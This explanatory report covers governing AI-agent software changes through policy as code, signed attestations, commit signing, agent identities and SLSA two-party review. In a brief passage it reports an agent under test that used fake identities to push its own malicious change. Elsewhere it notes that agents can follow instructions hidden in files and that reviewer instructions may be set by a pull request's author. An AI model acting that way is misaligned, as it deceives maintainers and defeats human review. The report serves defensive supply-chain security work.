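# Policy as Code and Signed Attestations for Governing Automated Software Changes

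## What must be shown about an automated change

Policy as code and signed attestations are two techniques for controlling how software changes reach the computers that run the software. With policy as code, a team writes its rules for accepting changes in a machine-readable language, keeps them under version control, and has a program check each change against them. An attestation is a signed, machine-readable statement about a piece of software, such as which source code it came from. Teams often use the two together, with attestations providing facts about a change and the rules specifying which facts are required before the change can proceed.

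Policy as code and signed attestations are both older than AI coding agents. Teams adopted them to stop attackers and careless insiders from slipping code into a product between the programmer and the customer. They can now also govern changes made by agents, which write much of the code at some companies. An agent here is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools and can edit files, run commands, and open or merge changes without a person typing the code.

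Estimates of how much code agents write depend on what is counted. Google's April announcement, *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), put the share of all its new code that was AI-generated and then approved by engineers at 75%, up from 50% the previous fall. Google did not say what unit it counted. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) pointed out that nobody has measured the share for the industry as a whole.

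A pull request is a proposal to add a set of changes to a project. On GitHub, the largest host of source code, agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas (2026), *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. The true share could be higher, because GitHub counts only the agents it can detect. The figure doesn't measure how many lines the agents wrote or how many of their drafts were accepted.

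The visible share is far smaller in the open-source packages that much other software depends on. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found a sign of AI involvement in 5.32% of commits in July 2026, up from 0.48% in August 2025. Most of those signs were declarations of AI assistance attached to the commit, so the study measures disclosure, and the number of unlabeled commits that had AI help is unknown.

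More drafts also mean more reviewing. Rojas reported that 87% of agent-started pull requests touch several files, compared with 79% of others. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from 718 firms that had adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The bottleneck at those firms was approval by engineers, the safeguard that Google cites.

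### From request to deployment

Suppose Ada owns a company's payments service, meaning she answers for how it behaves. One of the service's automated tests starts to fail, and Ada asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent edits three files, upgrades one library (ready-made code that the service relies on) and opens a pull request. Her colleague Ben reviews and approves the request. A build system then turns the code into a container image, which holds the program and nearly everything it needs to run, and the company deploys the image to the machines that handle customers' payments.

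Someone could alter or fake something at any step of this path. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry specification with separate levels for source and build integrity, lists these threats and gives a real example of each.

The agent's work first becomes a commit, which is a saved snapshot of the project with a message, a date and an author's name. Whoever makes the commit can set the name to anything, so Ada's name on a commit is weak evidence that Ada made it. Even a correct name does little to protect the project if that person means harm. At SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, a contractor with repository access pushed a commit that redirected cryptocurrency to the contractor.

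Review exists to catch commits like that one, and according to SLSA, a second reader could have caught the SushiSwap commit. But Ben's approval counts for little unless the source control platform, which hosts the repository and enforces its access and review rules, refuses unreviewed changes. The platform must also be secure. An attacker who broke into the PHP programming language's Git server inserted two malicious commits without going through review.

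The library upgrade is harder for Ben to judge than the three edited files. It may appear in the pull request as one changed version number, but the library's code can run to thousands of lines that he never sees. An attacker who controlled event-stream, an innocuous-looking package that other projects used, published a malicious version without a matching change to its source code.

The build system, or builder, then fetches the commit and its libraries, runs the build instructions and packages the result. That package may be very different from the code Ben read. The publisher of The Great Suspender, a browser extension, released a version it had not built from the source code it claimed to have used. At SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, attackers compromised the build system and planted a program that added malicious behavior during each build, so a reviewer could have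 read all the source code without finding anything wrong.

Release means uploading the image to a registry, from which other machines download it. At Codecov, which makes tools for measuring how much code a test suite covers, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where users downloaded the product, bypassing commit, review and build. Deployment has a more ordinary weakness, because production machines often request an image by its name and version label, and a registry can later attach the same label to a different image.

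SLSA groups these attacks under two headings. Source integrity means that the code reflects what its producer intended, went through the expected process and was not modified after acceptance. Build integrity means that the package comes from the correct, unmodified source. A project can have either without the other. At SushiSwap, a flawless build system would still have packaged the contractor's commit, so the package would have had build integrity but not source integrity.

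### Digests, signatures and attestations

A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file or commit. The common SHA-256 method turns an input of any size into 256 bits, usually printed as 64 characters, and changing a single letter gives an entirely different result. The same content always has the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches the digest of a given one. Trial and error would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Git, the version-control program that most teams use, identifies each commit by a digest of the files, the message, the author line and the previous commit's identifier, so nobody can rewrite an old commit without changing the identifier of every later one. Digests also remove the weakness in deployment, because production machines that request an image by digest instead of by label can detect a substitute.

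A digest alone is no evidence of where a file came from. To provide that evidence, a signer uses a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeping one private and publishing the other. To sign a file, a program computes its digest and combines the digest with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone who has the public key can then check that the signature matches both the file and the key. The check fails if the file has changed at all or if someone signed with a different private key, but not if a thief signed with the right one. The verifier also has to learn whose key it is from another source, such as a list that the company maintains or a service that vouches for identities. The signing identity is the person, service or workload that the verifier can tie to the signature.

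An attestation combines these parts. It names its subject by digest and makes a claim about that subject, and a signature covers the whole. The payments company's builder might issue one with this content: the image whose digest begins 9f2c came from commit 41ab in the payments repository, and this builder made it at 14:05 on Tuesday. Information of that kind, on where software came from and what process produced it, is provenance. (Companies also "self-attest", in writing, to customers or governments that they follow certain practices. Such a self-attestation is a declaration about the company's conduct, and it has no cryptographic tie to any particular image.)

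Signed attestations can catch unauthorized images that access permissions miss. A company could rely on permissions alone, allowing only reviewed commits to reach the builder and only the builder to write to the registry, and then infer that every image in the registry is genuine. According to SLSA, such configurations are "almost impossible to get right and keep right", since administrators grant too much access and people end up on the access lists who should not be there. With attestations, a forgotten account that can still upload files to the registry cannot produce the builder's signature, so a signature check exposes the upload.

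The drawback is heavy dependence on the builder. SLSA openly accepts this trade-off and recommends examining a few platforms with great care, then automatically checking everything they produce. But an attacker who controls the builder, as happened at SolarWinds, may be able to make it sign false statements, so SLSA's higher build levels require stronger protection for the builder and its signing key.

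Even an uncompromised signer can sign something false or leave something out. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) makes this point about evidence in general. Both writers work at JFrog, which sells software for storing and releasing packages, and they have an interest in selling more evidence, but they are right about this. A valid signature establishes that a known signer produced the statement and that it has not changed since, but not that it is true or complete.

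### Policy engines and gates

A person or program still has to read the attestations and act on them. A policy engine is a program that takes structured input (named fields and their values), applies the team's rules to it and returns a decision. For the payments service, one rule might be that an image may run only if the company's builder signed its provenance, the provenance names the payments repository, and someone other than Ada approved the commit. Checking all of this by hand would be tedious at a few deployments a week, and no one would do it at hundreds a day.

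Open Policy Agent, one such engine, separates the decision from its enforcement, as Kainan and Hershman note. When the engine returns "deny", another program has to stop the change. This happens at a gate, a point such as merge or deployment where a change stops unless it passes the required checks. Without a gate, even a correct rule only produces a warning in a log. At the merge gate, the source control platform blocks the agent's pull request from entering the main body of code, and at the deployment gate, the production system does not start the image.

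Gates also need a rule for missing evidence. Kainan and Hershman hold that a missing or unverifiable record should not pass, and it is hard to see how a gate could work otherwise, because if images without provenance passed, an attacker would have no reason to forge it. However, this rule also delays urgent, sound fixes when the service that stores attestations goes down.

### Five questions about one change

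Months after the deployment, an auditor may want to know how the agent's change reached production. Ada may want to know too, if something goes wrong. An accountable process lets them answer five questions from records rather than memory.

| Question | What addresses it | In the payments service |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the change? | Signed commits; for an agent, also session evidence, a signed record linking its session logs to the change | The agent's identity, and Ada's as the person who set the task |
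| Who accepted it? | Review rules on the source control platform, and a signed record of the review | Ben's approval, tied to the exact commit he read |
| What did the builder make from it? | Build provenance | The image's digest, tied to that commit |
| Which rules did the gates apply? | Policy as code, with a log of each decision | The version of the rules, the input and the result, at merge and at deployment |
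| Was the decision right? | Tests, expert review and later investigation | Whether the three edits and the upgrade were a sound way to fix the failing test |

Evidence that answers one question may not answer another. A build can have perfect provenance even if nobody reviewed the commit it came from, and a careful review doesn't help if the image in production was built from a different commit.

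Agents complicate the question of authorship. Kainan and Hershman argue that the usual controls assumed a change's author would remain available to explain its purpose to a reviewer or investigator. When an agent's session ends, there is no such colleague to ask. The contrast with human authors is slightly overstated, since engineers forget things and change jobs, and in this case Ada is still available. But Ada can explain only what she asked for. To learn why the agent upgraded that particular library, she would need a record of the session, because an ordinary commit need not identify the model, the tools it called or the instructions it had read.

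Signatures and rules cannot establish whether the decision was right. SLSA lists code quality among the things it does not cover. Kainan and Hershman describe a similar limit for policy engines, which can compare a reviewer's name with a list but cannot establish by such comparisons that a change meets a requirement written in prose. Tests and reviews address the question more directly, but their signed records are evidence only that the test passed or that Ben approved. The service could charge customers the wrong amount even if all the records of the payments change were genuine and both gates had applied the correct rules. To rule that out, someone who understands payments code has to examine the agent's changes to three files and a library.

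## Signing commits and naming the agent behind them

The agent's repair to the payments service first exists as a commit, so anyone who later asks who made the change will start there. Git stores a commit as a short block of text. A simplified version of this one might read:

```
tree 8c1e…
parent 30fa…
author Ada <ada@payments.example> 1791892800 +0000
committer Ada <ada@payments.example> 1791892800 +0000

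Fix failing refund test

Co-authored-by: Coding Agent <agent@payments.example>
```

The first line holds the digest of the project's files, and the second holds the digest of the previous commit. The author is whoever wrote the change, and the committer is whoever recorded it in Git. They differ when, for instance, Ben applies a patch that Ada emailed him. Git copies both names from settings on the machine where it runs without checking them, and the dates are just as easy to fake.

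To sign a commit, Git passes this whole block to a signing program and stores the resulting signature in the commit as an extra field. The signature therefore covers the files, the earlier history, both names, both dates and the message, but it doesn't prove that the names are true. For example, Ben can add his own valid signature to a commit that names Ada as the author.

The signature doesn't cover anything that happens to the commit afterwards. A branch is a movable label that Git keeps outside the commit, so someone with write access could point the main branch back at an old version with a known security flaw, and that version's signature would still be valid. The commit also doesn't record who pushed it (uploaded it to the shared repository); only the source control platform's logs can show that. It can't contain Ben's approval either, because he reviews a commit that already exists,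 and adding his name would change its digest.

### Keys and the "Verified" badge

The common signing methods differ mainly in how the verifier learns whose key made a signature and in what an attacker would have to steal to forge one.

| Method | How the verifier learns whose key it is | What a thief needs |
|---|---|---|
| GPG key | The owner uploads the public key to the platform | The private key; the owner can revoke it or set it to expire |
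| SSH key | The owner uploads the public key, often the one already used to log in | The private key; it has no built-in expiry, so the owner must remove it from the account |
| S/MIME certificate | An organization issues a certificate that names the holder | The private key; the organization can revoke the certificate |
| Short-lived certificate | The signer logs in, and an authority issues a certificate that lasts minutes | Control of the login |
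| Platform signing | The platform signs with its own key for a logged-in account | A login session or access token, or the platform's own key |

GitHub's *About commit signature verification* recommends GPG or SSH for most individuals and describes SSH signatures as the simplest to generate, partly because developers can reuse the key they log in with. However, a thief who copies a reused key can both push and sign commits. Short-lived certificates avoid leaving a valuable key on a laptop, but commits signed with them may not get GitHub's "Verified" badge. GitHub checks certificates against the list of authorities that Mozilla's browsers trust, so a company that uses another authority has to run its own check.

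A "Verified" badge on GitHub means that the signature was valid when GitHub checked it against a key on the named account, a certificate from a trusted authority or GitHub's own key. The badge isn't evidence that the account's owner made the commit personally, that anyone reviewed the code or that the author line is right.

By default, an unsigned commit gets no badge or warning. Developers can turn on vigilant mode, which labels unsigned commits in their name "Unverified". It also downgrades a commit to "Partially verified" if it lists them as the author but was signed by someone else.

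### How commit signing fails

A commit signed with a stolen key carries the owner's name and a valid badge, so the first sign of trouble may be a commit that the owner doesn't recognize. Revoking the key doesn't remove the badges from earlier commits, because GitHub checks a signature when the commit arrives, saves the result with a timestamp and doesn't check again, even if the key later expires or is revoked. This is a reasonable choice, since otherwise years of legitimate commits could lose their badges whenever an employee left, but it also means that the thief's commits keep theirs. An investigator who knows when the key leaked has to look up the saved timestamps and treat every later commit signed with that key as suspect. The date inside the commit is unreliable because the thief could have set it. An expired key that nobody stole is mostly a nuisance, because the owner's new commits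 show up as "Unverified" until the owner renews it.

Ordinary merging can also lose signatures. Rebasing replays a branch's commits on top of a newer version of the main branch, which gives each commit a new parent. The old signatures no longer match, and somebody has to sign again. GitHub's "Rebase and merge" button creates the new commits without signing them, because GitHub doesn't have the developer's private key. The commits then have badges on the original branch but not on the main branch. To avoid this, a developer can rebase and sign the commits on their own machine, then push the result.

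Squashing combines a branch's commits into a single new one, so whoever signed the original commits no longer appears as a signer on the main branch. This is easy to miss because GitHub signs commits made through its website with its own key, and the squashed commit therefore still has a badge.

The simplest failure is not requiring signatures. Administrators can make a branch refuse commits without a verified signature, but without that rule, a team relies on people noticing a missing badge. *Copilot commit signing* (2025) shows how weak this safeguard is. Its author copied the committer details of Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, into a new commit, and the forgery looked like the agent's work except for the missing badge. The author's organization did require signatures, but Copilot's agent couldn't sign its commits at the time, so the author had to turn the rule off to accept a genuine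 pull request from it.

### What a "Co-authored-by" line is worth

Most agents that identify themselves in a commit do so with text. A trailer is a "label: value" line at the end of a commit message, and the "Co-authored-by" trailer has long been used to share credit among people. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), agents usually add themselves with this trailer and leave the developer as the main author. Less often, the agent is the author, and some agents leave no mark.

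GitHub displays co-authors next to the author, which makes a `Co-authored-by` trailer look official, but GitHub accepts whatever someone types there. jvt.me's *How and why I attribute LLM-derived code* (2026) describes putting the model's name where a person's name would go, with an email address associated with the model's provider. This disclosure is honest and useful, though it is just as easy to delete an agent's trailer or credit an agent that never ran. If the commit is signed, the signature covers the trailer, which only shows that the signer included it.

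Software can also add false trailers. In April and May 2026, Microsoft's VS Code editor silently added Copilot as a co-author to commits, and its developers reversed the change after complaints. Attested Delivery's *ADR 0005* (2026), a design decision from a project on signed software delivery, cites the incident as a reason not to use "Co-authored-by" to record tool use. It argues that the line is a claim about authorship, while tool use is a fact about process, and that the two belong in separate fields.

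The Linux kernel project has such a field. According to Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance*, the kernel's rules prescribe an "Assisted-by" trailer with the agent's name and model version. They also forbid agents to add "Signed-off-by", a trailer with which a contributor legally certifies the right to submit the code. (Despite its name, it involves no cryptography.)

Attested Delivery counted at least four incompatible formats for recording AI involvement and adopted one with 18 fields, including the tool and a session identifier. A script on the developer's machine fills them in, and if the script fails, the commit goes ahead without them. The project then copies the fields into signed build provenance. The extra detail is useful, but the fields are still text, and the signature on the provenance shows only that the builder copied them.

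Most counts of agent-written code rely on trailers because they are easy to search for. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds one by default, and *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) collected 7.8 million commits with that trailer over 13 months. But researchers can't determine what share of all commits agents write without also knowing how many agent commits have no trailer.

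Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports that 14.5% of commits in a personal measurement project had trailers marking agent authorship. When discussing the figure, Jarmak doesn't describe the repositories or give the number of commits, so it can't represent software in general. Jarmak calls it a floor on visible, trailer-marked authorship and warns that it doesn't measure agents' total contribution. A preregistered replication couldn't estimate the share beyond the marked commits, and Jarmak discarded an earlier, exploratory range. The count also treated every trailer as true, so the floor is slightly too high if some were false, as in the VS Code incident.

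Other counts are much lower. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* found explicit signs of AI in 2.93% of 589,798 commits over the year to July 2026. In *AgentTorrent* (2026), 19 of 1,000 randomly sampled commits credited one of six agent tools. The analyst firm RedMonk found under 1% in fifteen large projects for the first half of 2026. The critical-packages study found 4.13% over the same months, but it covered 5,682 repositories and looked for four kinds of signal, while RedMonk looked for two. Because these figures depend so much on the sample and the search terms, they are a poor guide to how much code agents write.

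Commit metadata can miss most of the work agents do. _Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE_ (2026) describes a project in which language-model sessions wrote a computer-checked proof and generated all 2,778 commits. Only 788 commits (28.4%) named an agent as author or co-author, and the other 1,990 appeared to be human work. Early in the project, agents running on developers' machines used the Git credentials already there, and the team set up separate bot identities and commit trailers later. The figures from one project can't be used to correct counts for others, but the cause is common. Amplifying, which tracks the public traces of coding agents, finds no countable signal for 13 of the 35 agents on its list because they work through the developer's own identity.

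### Whose key the agent uses

A signature can identify an agent more reliably than a trailer, as long as the agent doesn't sign as someone else. Whoever configures the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, credentials and instructions, chooses which identity the agent signs with. Suppose customers report double charges six months after the payments change, and an investigator opens the agent's commit.

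Running the agent on Ada's laptop and letting it sign with her key is the worst of the three choices, and the easiest to make by accident. The investigator can establish that someone or something with access to the key made the commit, but can't tell from the signature whether it was Ada or the agent. Ada could blame the agent for her own mistake, or be blamed for one of the agent's that she never saw. The company also can't withdraw the agent's ability to sign without replacing Ada's key.

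A shared bot key at least separates agents from people. The investigator can tell that the commit came from one of the company's agents, or from someone who copied the key. But the investigator can't tell from the signature which agent made the commit, in which session, or who set the task. If the key leaks, every later commit signed with it is in doubt. Agents often share other credentials too. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach online services, and only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities.

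A team can reduce the risk of a stolen signing key by letting the platform hold it. GitHub will mark a bot's commits as verified if the bot logs in as itself and supplies no custom author or committer. This means the team can't list Ada as the author and has to name her in the commit message instead.

GitHub's agent works in much the same way. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), Copilot is the author of each commit, the person who assigned the task is the co-author, and a trailer links to the session logs. Two weeks later, GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced that the agent now signs every commit, which lets it work in repositories that require signed commits.

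This makes the co-author line stronger evidence than usual. Anyone can type a false name into the line, but a forger who also wants the badge has to get GitHub's system to sign a commit with that name. However, every Copilot customer's commits have the same author, so the badge can't show which task or instructions led to a particular commit.

With a workload identity, each running copy of the agent gets its own credential. Under SPIFFE, an open standard, an authority checks properties of the process requesting a certificate, such as the machine and account it runs under, and issues one that soon expires. Attested Delivery includes a similar plan for agents that run inside GitHub's automation service, using short-lived certificates from the signing service Sigstore. The investigator could then trace the payments commit to one run, even if the company had a thousand copies of the same agent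 running that day.

The certificate identifies the process but doesn't show why it acted. If an agent followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a file, the resulting commit would still have a valid signature. Otsuka and colleagues separate four meanings of an agent's identity: the trained model, the configured agent with its prompt and tools, the running workload, and the authority a person has delegated to it. A workload certificate covers only the running workload. Someone could change the agent's prompt without changing its credentials, and a developer's published document about a model doesn't prove that the same model was running.

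Standards don't yet fill these gaps. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and guidelines in April 2026 and rated only SPIFFE and its companion work on cloud workloads as ready for production. Both cover identity but not permissions. A more ambitious draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force still had unwritten security sections. NIST, the US standards agency, had published a concept paper without implementation guidance.

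Otsuka and colleagues consider the gaps structural, partly because a model can respond differently to the same input, so no credential can guarantee what an agent will do. This seems overstated for commits. Ada's key doesn't guarantee what Ada will do either, and a commit signature only has to identify who made a change that already exists. There is still no agreed and verifiable way to attach the model, configuration and task to the signature, but that is a more mundane problem.

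The payments company can do most of this now. It gives the agent a workload identity, puts the agent's name on the author line, and has the harness, not the model, write Ada's name and the task number into the commit message before signing. It also keeps Ada's private key off any machine where the agent runs, since an agent that can reach the key can sign as her. If Ben squashes the branch on GitHub's website, the commit that the builder uses will carry GitHub's signature, so the company must keep the original commit for the investigator.

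## Requiring review and recording how a change was accepted

A signature on the agent's commit can show who made the change to the payments service, but not who accepted it. Ben's approval has to be recorded outside the commit, usually on the source control platform. An auditor will also want evidence that the platform would have blocked the change without his approval. The *Source* requirements in version 1.2 of the SLSA specification set out four levels of such evidence.

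### The four source levels

Level 1 requires only a modern version-control system such as Git, which gives every version a permanent identifier. A team that keeps its code on a shared drive instead may be unable to tell which version it released.

Level 2 protects the history. The platform records who made each change to a branch, when they made it, and which commit the branch pointed to afterwards. A branch may only move to a commit that descends from the current one, which prevents the rollbacks that commit signatures can't detect. In Git, this means turning off force-pushing, which overwrites a branch's history. The platform must also issue signed provenance for each new commit on the branch.

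At Level 3, SLSA lets the company choose its own rules and which branches to protect. The platform has to enforce the rules on those branches continuously and record which of them it enforced. A written policy isn't enough, so if the company claims to test every commit before accepting it to the main branch, the platform has to refuse untested commits.

Level 4 adds two-party review, which requires two trusted people to agree to every change before it enters a protected branch. SLSA's maintainers wrote in April 2025 that they had put off this requirement because contributors couldn't agree on it. Required review is one of the first controls companies turn on, but a project with one maintainer has nobody to give the second approval. SLSA's maintainers put two-party review at the top level so that small projects could still reach Level 3. They also called it the strongest control against many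 kinds of tampering with source code.

The two people must approve the final version, so a commit added after Ben's approval needs a new review. GitHub cancels the old approval automatically only if an administrator has turned that setting on. SLSA also describes a pull request in which one commit adds malicious code and the next removes it. Reviewers who look only at the combined change can miss the malicious commit, which enters the project's history, where a developer or a build could still use it. Squashing the branch into one commit prevents this, which is a good reason to squash even though the original signatures disappear from the main branch.

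### Source provenance and lapses in a rule

Source provenance is the platform's signed record of how a commit reached a branch. For the payments change, it might record that commit 41ab entered the main branch at 13:50 on Tuesday through a pull request, that Ben approved that exact commit, and that the platform was enforcing required review at the time. The platform has to create this record when the branch changes, because one assembled months later would be much easier to fake.

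SLSA leaves the format of the full record open, since platforms work in different ways, and standardizes only a signed summary that names the commit, the repository and the level reached. The specification's list of values for the level stops at 3, apparently an oversight, so a company that follows the text literally has to report two-party review as a custom property alongside the level.

A rule's record begins with the first commit that the rule protected, and a lapse restarts it. Suppose the payments company has required review since March. In June, an administrator turns the rule off to push an urgent fix and turns it back on an hour later. The company can then claim continuous review only from the next commit, even if the fix was harmless. The only exception is for removing content for legal or privacy reasons. Without the restart rule, an administrator could suspend review whenever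 it was inconvenient and still claim an unbroken record. The summary doesn't include the record's length, so a customer can't tell from it whether the rule has been in force for two years or since last week.

All of this depends on being able to trust the platform and its administrators. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* notes that repository owners and administrators can merge an unapproved pull request. Curtmola, one of the researchers behind the tool gittuf, told the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) that whoever controls a compromised server could edit the policy, misuse the new privileges and then restore the old policy. Users would have no independent way to check the server's activity log.

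gittuf moves the check out of the platform. Yelgundhalli and Cappos (2024), in *Introducing gittuf*, point out that Git has no policies of its own and no list of whose keys to trust. With gittuf, the people in charge of a repository sign a policy that lists which keys may change which branches and files. The policy and a signed log of branch updates are stored in the repository itself, so anyone with a copy can check the history against the rules without trusting GitHub.

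*Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* reports that the protection holds even if an attacker controls the platform or some of the developers who set policy. It required less than 4% extra storage and under 0.59 seconds to verify each push on repositories as busy as those of Git and Kubernetes. The project is still fairly young. OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating* (2025) announced its move to the foundation's incubating stage in June 2025.

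gittuf's design document defines an actor as any party, "human or bot", and identifies each one by a signing key. Ada's key and her agent's key could therefore together satisfy a rule that requires two signatures. To require signatures from two people, the company has to list only keys that belong to people.

### Who must approve Ada's change

SLSA does distinguish people from keys. It defines a "trusted person" as a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes, so an agent's approval doesn't count towards two-party review, however well the agent reviews. Two-party review requires either one trusted person to upload the change and another to review it, or two trusted people to review it. An older version of SLSA stated more directly that a change needs one approval if its proposer is trusted and two otherwise.

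The agent uploaded the payments change, so Ben's approval isn't enough. Ada can give the second approval, but she has to review the finished change first, because writing the prompt doesn't count as approving the result. She asked the agent to fix a failing test, and she may not know that it also upgraded a library. If she instead checked the agent's work and uploaded it herself, Ben's approval would be enough.

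On GitHub, by contrast, Ada's approval of a pull request doesn't count towards the required number if she asked Copilot for the change, according to *Review output from Copilot*. This sensibly stops her from having Copilot write a change and then approving it alone. But GitHub documents the restriction only for its own agent. If another company's agent opens the pull request from its own account, Ada isn't the author, and her approval could be the only one.

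A second agent could also do the reviewing. An early form of this problem arose on GitHub, where people found that they could have their own automation approve their pull requests. GitHub (2022) added a setting to block such approvals but left them allowed by default to avoid breaking existing workflows.

Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval count towards the required number (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can restrict it to certain files, and new commits cancel the approval. If the payments company turned it on for the files in question and required only one approval, one agent could write the change and another could approve it without a person reading it.

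| Who wrote and who approved | SLSA two-party review | GitHub with one required approval |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot wrote it for Ada, and only Ada approved | Not met | Blocked |
| Another company's agent wrote it for Ada, and only Ada approved | Not met | Can merge |
| An agent wrote and uploaded it, and only Ben approved | Not met | Can merge |
| Another company's agent wrote it, and Copilot approved with the feature on | Not met | Can merge |
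| An agent wrote it, and Ada and Ben both approved | Met | Can merge |

A company that wants stricter rules for agents may have to build them itself. GitLab's feature request *Require additional approvals for merge requests with AI-authored commits* describes a customer who wanted two human approvals for agents' changes and one for everyone else's, which the platform had no built-in way to require. On GitHub, the simplest solution is probably to apply the same rule to every author. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a rule that requires a set number of approvals from a named team for chosen files. The payments company could require two approvals from the payments team for every file in the repository and keep bots out of the team. If the agent is Copilot, Ada's approval won't count, so Ben will need another colleague.

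### What human reviewers catch

Two approvals provide little assurance if neither reviewer reads the code. SLSA acknowledges that it doesn't currently address reviewers who approve blindly, miss a well-disguised flaw or collude with the author. The best evidence so far on how often people read agents' changes carefully comes from one company.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

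The company coped largely by automating review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. A smaller proportion of human reviews also included written comments. People commented on about 39% of all pull requests at the start and about 21% at the end, or, by calculation, 44% and 31% of the ones they reviewed. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

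These figures don't prove that reviewers stopped reading, since a good change may need no comment. They also describe trends at a single company. The study compares developers before and after they adopted AI only to estimate output, so its evidence about review is weaker. But a company that leaves a third of its pull requests unreviewed doesn't have two-party review, and an approval without comment satisfies the rule even if the reviewer didn't read the change carefully.

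He and colleagues found no decline in the quality measures they had. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers weren't unusually likely to open a bug fix in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the measures miss many defects and all long-term maintenance costs. The measures are even less informative about security, because developers can't undo a malicious change until someone notices it.

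Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for code that repeats what the project already has, a flaw that reviewers might overlook. Duplicated code is risky to maintain because a developer may fix a bug in one copy and miss the other. For 617 pull requests in one busy Python project, they used a model to compare the meaning of each new function with that of every existing function, then kept the highest similarity score for each pull request. The average score was 0.287 for agents, 1.87 times the average of 0.153 for people.

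Huang and colleagues then ran an emotion classifier on review comments from 3,858 pull requests across popular Python projects. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad than comments on human work, and less often angry or disgusted. They conclude that reviewers overlook problems because plausible-looking code makes them less vigilant.

The duplication result is interesting, though it comes from one project. The evidence doesn't establish the blind spot, because Huang and colleagues didn't check whether reviewers had pointed out the duplicated code. A reviewer can use a neutral tone to ask for a rewrite, and people may feel less anger towards a machine. The classifier was also trained on general English rather than technical discussion.

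Human review sometimes stops a deliberate attack. In July 2026, according to the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent under test used fake identities to support its own malicious change to an open-source project, and a human maintainer refused to approve it.

### Exempting a trusted robot

SLSA allows an organization to grant a "trusted robot" a perpetual exception to two-party review, which could let a bot merge changes that two people haven't reviewed. Its examples are Dependabot, GitHub's tool for upgrading libraries, and bots that move code between repositories. An earlier draft of SLSA described a trusted robot as able to "propose and/or approve" changes, but version 1.2 drops that phrase from the definition. An organization can therefore exempt an agent's changes from review, but it can't count the agent as one of the two reviewers.

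The case for exempting some agents from review is that human attention is limited. If Ben has to approve forty trivial changes a day, he will probably read the forty-first less carefully, and that might be the one that matters. It is better for companies to decide in advance which pull requests may go through without human review, as He and colleagues recommend, than to let overloaded reviewers decide by default. It would also be odd to exempt Dependabot, whose upgrades bring in unread library code, but never exempt an agent that corrects spelling in comments.

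SLSA's list of threats includes two attacks that exploit exceptions to code review. In the first, a robot may submit a generated file without review, and an attacker takes over the robot and submits malicious code. SLSA recommends requiring two people to review the change anyway, "ignoring the robot". In the second, a company exempts documentation, which it defines as any file whose name ends in ".md", and an attacker submits a malicious program called help.md. Here SLSA recommends removing such exceptions altogether. A company that lets Copilot approve only documentation files would be taking a similar risk. The specification permits this exception even though SLSA advises against it in its own threat model.

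SLSA also requires that a trusted robot act only in explicitly defined contexts and that no single person be able to influence its identity or codebase. An agent can meet the identity requirement if it has its own credential that no single administrator can issue or copy.

Controlling changes to the codebase gives less assurance about an agent than about a bot like Dependabot. Dependabot's behavior depends mostly on its code, so a company that trusts the process for changing that code has good reason to trust the bot. An agent's behavior also depends on the model, its standing instructions, the task and whatever it reads along the way. Teams can put the harness and standing instructions through two-party review like any other code. TODO Group (2026) describes OpenFab, which does part of this by keeping the agent's instructions in a version-controlled file. OpenFab also requires a set number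 of human approvals and records them as evidence.

Those measures might technically satisfy the condition, but Ada still writes the task alone. If the agent can merge whatever she asks for, she can put code into the payments service without anyone else's agreement, which two-party review should prevent. Someone outside the company might also get code in by hiding instructions in a library's documentation. The vendor could also change the model without asking the company.

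Reviewing agents can fail the condition even when it is read literally. Qodo's *GitHub Copilot code review* states that Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch under review, so the author of a pull request could change the instructions used to review it. Qodo sells a competing product, so a company should test the claim on its own setup before letting Copilot approve anything.

An exception is easiest to defend for an agent with a fixed, reviewed task and output that an ordinary program can check completely. For example, if an agent only reformats code, a program can confirm that the code still compiles to exactly the same result. The payments agent is very different, because Ada can ask it for anything and its mistakes could cost customers money. If the company exempts another agent, it should record the exemption in the provenance of the affected commits, because an auditor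 may otherwise assume that two people read them.

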